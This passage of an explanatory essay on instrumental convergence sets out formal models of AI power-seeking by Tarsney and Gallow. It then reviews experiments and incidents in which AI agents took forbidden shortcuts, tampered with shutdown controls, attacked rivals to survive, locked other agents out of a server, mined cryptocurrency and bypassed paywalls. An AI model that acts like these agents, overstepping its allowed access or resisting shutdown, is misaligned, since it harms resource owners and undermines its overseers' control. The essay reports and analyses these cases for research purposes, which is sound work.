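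Tarsney considers measuring power as the average, over all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give each set. In the three-outcome case, this measure is about 0.69 for removal and 0.65 for the boost. Because it ranks removal higher, it makes the wrong prediction about a population of hard-to-please agents.

Resources can differ in the same way. Fire engines, for example, mostly prevent bad outcomes, while a research laboratory mostly raises the chance of a rare good one. Even if both were free, we could not predict which one an agent would choose just from knowing that it wants resources.

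### Absolute power and balanced powers

The two kinds of agent no longer disagree if one position offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power corresponds to the whole triangle, so no maximizer can do better in any other position, whatever its goal.

Absolute power is unlikely, but near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose the foundation can give any project a 98 percent chance, with 1 percent for each of the others. A hard-to-please foundation then gets an expected utility of 0.98, compared with 0.6 from the boost and 0.5 from removal. An easy-to-please foundation gets 0.99, so it still slightly prefers removal, which gives it 1. A foundation whose middle project has a utility below about 0.98 prefers near-absolute power to both alternatives.

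Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such agents would be tempted to seek it unless doing so required a very large sacrifice or their prospects were already very good. An easy-to-please foundation that can remove its least favorite project has a utility of 1, so it would accept no risk to gain complete control. A hard-to-please foundation in the same position has a utility of 0.5, so it would try for complete control whenever its chance of success was above one half, even if failure left it with nothing.

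In a world of many balanced powers, no agent can come close to controlling everything. Seeking power usually carries great risks and closes off other desirable options, such as a quiet private life. The agent's goal determines which it chooses among limited positions that resemble removal and boosting. The predictions are therefore strongest for a single dominant AI, and Tarsney doesn't try to establish whether there will be one.

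### Gallow's random desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws goals at random but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that every outcome has the same average value to Sia across the random draws. He also assumes that values are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of another. These assumptions rule out a population in which almost all agents are easy to please or almost all are hard to please.

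Gallow also considers what he calls grand-world decisions, which describe outcomes in more detail by including the action Sia took. He does this because real agents can care about which actions they take. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to turn people into computers.

Under this assumption, a school the foundation wins with a large budget is a different outcome from a school it wins with a small one. No lottery is then available from both positions, so neither region can contain the other, and Tarsney's inclusion and interiority relations never hold. Much of the difference between the two philosophers' results comes from this choice of how to describe outcomes.

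Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. If its only choice is whether to seize a power station, the probability that it does so is one half. He finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or makes several choices in sequence.

The first bias is toward options that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an option's possible outcomes. The measure is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss and 0.5 for equal chances of four outcomes. The expected utility of an option with many possible outcomes averages many random values, so it is rarely very high. The utility of a certain outcome is a single random value, so it is more often the highest available and also more often the lowest. In Gallow's illustration, where desires follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses the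 certain outcome about 38 percent of the time, the coin toss about 33 percent and the four-outcome option about 29 percent.

The bias can't become very large in a one-off decision. Gallow proves that with n options, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three options, each has at least a 25 percent chance, so none can have more than 50 percent.

Another bias, which can be strong, favors choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one per day. Each day it can take the prize and end the game or wait for the next, but it must take the fifth if it gets that far. If its desires for the prizes follow the same distribution, the first prize is the best one 20 percent of the time, so Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 80 percent.

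Finally, Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of the two it now prefers. Changing them leads to a third outcome, a with changed desires, and is the better choice only if Sia now prefers that outcome to both of the others. Gallow shows that Sia is more than 50 percent likely to keep its desires, and that the probability is two thirds if the values of the three outcomes follow the same distribution.

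Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result can survive this objection because he claims only that an agent judging the whole future by its present desires will more often choose to keep those desires.

### Why Gallow finds no drive for resources

Gallow accepts that resources and power might well help Sia but, like Thorstad, denies that Sia is therefore likely to pursue them. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources would only delay the delivery. Some people reply that a superintelligence would lose little by collecting resources. Gallow answers that what counts as a loss depends on what an agent wants, so the reply assumes something about Sia's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more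 capable agent is less likely to fail and needs less time and material for the same task.

Gallow doesn't think any of the three biases amounts to seeking resources or eliminating people. Better technology or greater intelligence may make the future less predictable, and the outcome of a plan to exterminate humanity depends on how people respond. A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions. People might threaten Sia's desires in some ways and help satisfy them in others.

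He uses Russian roulette to show that a bias toward more choices isn't a bias toward survival. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds, there are six plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If Sia is equally likely to choose each plan, the probability that it pulls the trigger at least once is five sixths.

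This result depends on treating survival after one pull and survival after two as unrelated outcomes. An agent that only wants to be alive never plays. Similarly, the closet with eight numbered cots attracted the robot because near-identical outcomes were counted separately.

Readers raised a related objection in the comments on an online draft of Gallow's paper. One of them, Jeremy Gillen, imagined an agent with a million steps in which to change the world, which can spend early steps on better technology or more resources. He expected most agents with random goals to do so. Gallow replied that two biases compete, because an early step toward power leads to more plans but also leaves more to chance, and that he had no idea which would be stronger. Gillen then pointed out that the proof of equal odds compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about first moves. Any two complete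 plans can be equally likely to be preferred even if nearly all of the best plans begin with better technology.

An example, which comes from neither of them, shows what Gillen's argument requires. Sia can move a marker one step left or right, or fetch a tool and move it ten steps left or right. If the four final positions have independent values from the same distribution, the best one requires the tool half the time. If instead the two nearby positions are so similar that Sia values them equally, while positions far apart still have independent values, fetching the tool is better two times out of three. This is because the tool gives Sia access to outcomes that differ more. Another commenter objected that agents will value similar worlds similarly, which Gallow's independence assumption excludes. Relaxing that assumption would probably make resources more attractive than his results suggest.

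### Where Tarsney and Gallow differ

Gallow and Thorstad both find some truth in instrumental convergence, but neither thinks it shows by itself that advanced AI would be catastrophic. They also agree that detailed predictions require information about how agents get their goals. Thorstad reads Gallow as showing that power-seeking "in any problematic sense" does not follow without more substantive assumptions about the agents.

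Gallow and Tarsney disagree about whether power belongs on the list of convergent goals. Gallow warns that some definitions make the claim trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, more of it can't be bad, but the same is true of free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, since they imply that agents will take risks to gain power. His definitions also don't depend on what the agent wants. Tarsney's argument is stronger, although Gallow is right that gaining power usually requires giving something up.

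Gallow's agents can dislike the act of seizing something, but Tarsney leaves such preferences out of his main model. He accepts that if they were included, an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power would not seek it, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, and he suspects that agents would still favor power on balance.

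Gallow and Tarsney also respond differently to modest probabilities. Gallow stresses that being more likely than the alternatives isn't the same as being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either. Tarsney thinks a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know the probability that such an agent would try when it had a limited chance of success and much to lose by failing. Estimating that would require a well-supported distribution of goals, which neither of them has.

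### When one agent's gain is another's loss

In Tarsney's framework, an agent can gain power without anyone else losing any. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order. If instead they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't block it.

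Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things and don't defer to one another. He leaves open when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal, and says a formal answer would be valuable. The answer probably varies with the kind of resource. An agent that takes another's iron ore leaves the owner with less, but it can copy the owner's smelting method without taking the method away.

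## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

In the models, the theorist either chooses the agent's utility function or draws it at random. Most AI agents today are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line and are given tasks in ordinary language. Nobody can directly determine the utility function of such a system, so researchers have to study behavior. They put agents in situations where extra resources would help and record whether the agents take them.

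### What would count as a test

Suppose an agent has 100 credits of computing time to finish a data analysis, and another team has 400. If the agent cares only about finishing and more credits would help, the models predict that it will take some of the other team's, even though nobody told it to. They make no such prediction if more credits would make no difference. A test therefore has to vary how useful the resource is. It should also vary what the agent loses by taking it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), acquiring real resources can use up time or provoke responses that make them less valuable.

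Other causes can produce the same behavior. Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines seizing power, and an agent may be continuing such a story. If the prompt tells the agent to succeed by any means, it may be following instructions. The resource may also be the goal itself. In a pricing game from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents, each trying to maximize profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This collusion should worry regulators, but it is weak evidence about instrumental goals because profit was already the agents' goal.

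### Answers to written scenarios

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second language model judges whether each answer contains the relevant kind of reasoning.

The benchmark is a poor test of resource acquisition. None of its categories is about resources, though running extra copies would take computing power. The model also writes answers without taking any actions. Some scenarios push the model toward misbehavior, such as one where it reports to a boss who cares only about results and may replace it.

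Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to study how reinforcement learning changes a model. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released snapshots from each stage of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

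| Stage of training | Answers flagged, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 |
| After learning from comparisons | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 |
| Final model | 9 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the count then stayed between 26 and 31 until it jumped at step 200. It had returned to 29 by the next snapshot, so the peak may be noise. At the peak, the main judge and a second one agreed on only 55 percent of answers, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

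The decline is better supported. Between the first and last stages, 13 answers stopped counting as instrumental reasoning and only 3 started. A larger model from the same family fell from 27 flagged answers to 17. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for solving a math problem gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. This fits the formal models, in which an agent takes a resource only if it can use the resource toward its goal. But the final model may just be less likely to write such reasoning down.

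### Worlds with scarce energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put language models into a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. Each agent loses energy at every step and dies when it has none left. It can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt describes the world and the possible actions but gives the agent no goal.

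In the harshest trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy in the world. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. The averages and spreads match six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83 percent means five attacks.

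When Masumori and Ikegami described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked only once in six trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of its trials. If the wording had no effect on GPT-4o, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. If the effect is real, it suggests that the model was responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in, since the energy was equally useful whether or not the situation was called a game.

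Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits oriented toward survival. This claim differs from instrumental convergence, in which survival is a means to some other goal. In one experiment, the agents had no task, so energy served only to keep them alive. In another, the agents were told to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. If survival were only a means to the treasure, the first three models would have had no reason to give up the treasure for it, unless they expected to die on the way.

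The experiments also produced an example of satiation. In a world with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave their agents the goal of keeping their own electricity running. Four copies of the same model drew on a shared reserve that refilled over time. The copies couldn't communicate or see what the others took. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, keeping demand fixed and changing how fast the reserve refilled.

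All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand and overdrew it when it could not. In the scarcest condition, demand was 1.2 times the reserve's maximum refill rate. Over the first 12 rounds, the agents requested an average of 1.21 times that rate, about what they needed, though the averages for individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48. The reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents then had less electricity for the rest of the run.

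Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish but far-sighted maximizers, with a discount factor of 0.95, would have sustained the reserve. The agents depleted it, which looked more like the behavior of maximizers that care less about the future, much like Thompson's impatient AI, which takes everything now instead of a steady tribute. Electricity was nearly all of the agents' assigned goal, so the experiment is better evidence about their patience than about whether they seek resources for other ends.

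### When a shortcut helps

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closest to the test described above. They gave agents seven office-like tasks on simulated computers. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the agent could either reduce usage and request an extension or move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a computing job through an account with a larger quota than its own. Most of the other shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown or maintenance controls.

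Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the simulated computer, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the first and last conditions below, and the rest follow from the differences and total they report.

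| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

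The drop from 17 to 1 is the clearest evidence that usefulness matters, because the policy permitted the shortcut in both conditions. These 18 cases, out of 86 in total, therefore broke no rule. Where a clear policy forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2 percent.

The region model helps explain why blocking the official route had such a large effect. An agent that can finish its task properly gains nothing from the shortcut, just as the bridge builder with a second hill had no need to quarry the first. When the official route was open, agents finished the task in 98.9 percent of runs. Blocking that route creates the situation in Theorem 2, where the agent can do better only by taking something.

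This may also be why raising the stakes had no effect. The researchers raised them only when the official route worked, so agents could succeed without the shortcut. Whether higher stakes would push agents toward the shortcut when the official route is blocked remains untested. The result still counts against the idea that urgent language alone causes the behavior.

Even with the route blocked, agents took the shortcut in only 18 percent of runs. A maximizer that cared only about the task would take it whenever it could find it. Some agents may have failed to find it, but others clearly held back. After cutting its use of the cloud service, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred 500 credits from another team. It took only what the task needed, as the formal models predict for a satiable goal. GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked route but reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

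Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each. Three of the seven tasks, including the one about credits but not the one about the computing quota, accounted for 73 cases.

In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on those three tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when agents were reminded of the policy, when the prompt stated the limit, or when agents had an approved way to report the obstacle. A way to report the obstacle changes the agents' options, so a maximizer might respond to it. The reminder should matter less to a maximizer that already knows the policy. In the main experiment, agents had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before 69 of the 83 shortcuts that a closer review confirmed.

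Agents rarely showed signs of suspecting a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of them the agent didn't take the shortcut. They accept that agents may have had suspicions they didn't express. They also say that usefulness for one task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. Each task had a shortcut designed for it, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents with different goals would seek the same resource.

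### Agents that compete for one server

Tarsney left open when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal. An experiment by Anthropic shows one situation in which AI agents disempower one another. Anthropic had three copies of a Claude model rewrite the same program on a shared server, but told each to use a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another as saboteurs and interfered with one another's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

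The agents took control of the server without being told to because it helped them finish the job, which meets the first part of the test. The second part requires a comparison with agents whose goals were compatible, which Anthropic doesn't report. In the published account, agents mostly tried to keep the others from undoing their work, which is a narrower aim than gaining as much control as possible.

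Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would have no reason to give the server back if it were indifferent to the others' work. The truces suggest that Mythos 5 gives some weight to that work, or expects its users to.

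Agents can also use up a shared resource without conflict. In another of the company's experiments, agents with no way to coordinate submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. They sent up to 30 requests a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

### Incidents during training and testing

The clearest account of an agent diverting resources outside an experiment is *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, a coding agent trained on Alibaba's cloud servers. When a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team first suspected a faulty configuration or an intruder. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found that the agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer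 and had used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

The ROME team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but gives little evidence that they were instrumental. The team says the tasks neither asked for mining nor required it, and it doesn't describe any way the currency could have helped the agent. The agent might have been trying out commands it had learned from text, or it might have had a plan that didn't show up in the logs. The team doesn't report how much computing power the agent diverted, for how long, or whether the agent earned anything.

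ROME took resources without instructions but with no visible benefit to its task, so it meets only the first half of the test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported four kinds of cases with a much clearer link to a task. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and worked around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes one case, in which the model obtained total vote counts from a dashboard that normally charges for its data, but did not access or change any voter registration records.

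Data and server access count as resources, but none of the four kinds of action amounts to stockpiling. In most cases, the model ran into a restriction while working on a task and bypassed it instead of stopping. This resembles the experiment with blocked official routes. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

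The July incidents happened during pre-release cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorized access to real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Breaking into systems is often the assigned task in such tests, so these incidents are weaker evidence of an uninstructed motive than the vote counts are.

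Incidents show what agents do when the consequences are real, but they are hard to interpret as a group because companies decide what to look for and what to publish, and a list of incidents leaves out the times an agent met a similar obstacle and stopped. Anthropic has published some of this missing information in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which describes an automated search through transcripts of recent evaluations of unreleased models. The search found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sealed test environment to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of an outside system.

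Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran it with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company called concerning. In every case where a model took harmful actions, it first stated that its environment was simulated. Because the models were right, the results may overstate the harm they would do on a real system, but they might also mistake a real system for a simulation.

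### Whether trained agents resemble the agents in the models

Current agents sometimes change their behavior when someone calls their situation a game or reminds them of a policy they have already read, which a maximizer with a fixed goal would not do. Their behavior also varies more between models than with the stakes of the task. In the shortcut experiment, agents tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

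*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends a more general version of this objection. It argues that accounts of instrumental convergence treat an intelligent agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. The paper also argues that a truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible, because many competing values help an agent cope with an unpredictable world. The description fits people, but the prediction about AI relies on an analogy with evolution. Having many values also doesn't rule out acquiring a lot, since people with many values have built empires.

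The opposing argument is that current training makes agents more like the maximizers in the formal models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior leads to success, and Anthropic observes that more capable AI models work for longer partly because they get past more obstacles on their own. It also warns that agents may interpret instructions literally and pursue them at the expense of broader aims. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes, for example, also cares about the size and price, and an agent that overlooks these unstated limits behaves more like a paperclip maximizer than a thoughtful assistant would.

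The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. OLMo's flagged answers became rarer during it, but ROME's mining also happened during it. OLMo was solving problems with checkable answers, and nothing it could seize would have made an answer more correct, while ROME had tools, a network and a supply of processors. This difference would matter under the formal models. Krakovna and Kramar's theory concerns situations that training doesn't cover, and neither case tests it directly. A study that followed a tool-using agent through training, as Alparslan and colleagues followed OLMo, would be more informative than either case.

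Capability alone doesn't determine how a model treats its rivals either. In the Sugarscape trials, GPT-4o attacked, but GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. In the server experiment, newer Claude models often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to carry out a task and its willingness to cooperate are separate.

Longer tasks could make a forbidden shortcut more likely without any change in the agent, because they contain more obstacles. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 18 percent of the situations where the proper route is blocked, the average in the shortcut experiment. If it meets ten such obstacles and each choice is independent, the chance that it takes at least one shortcut is about 86 percent. For an agent with a rate of 2 percent, the chance is about 18 percent. It stays at zero only for an agent that never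 takes shortcuts. GPT-5.5 took none in its 168 runs, but 168 short runs are too few to rule out a rate of 1 or 2 percent.
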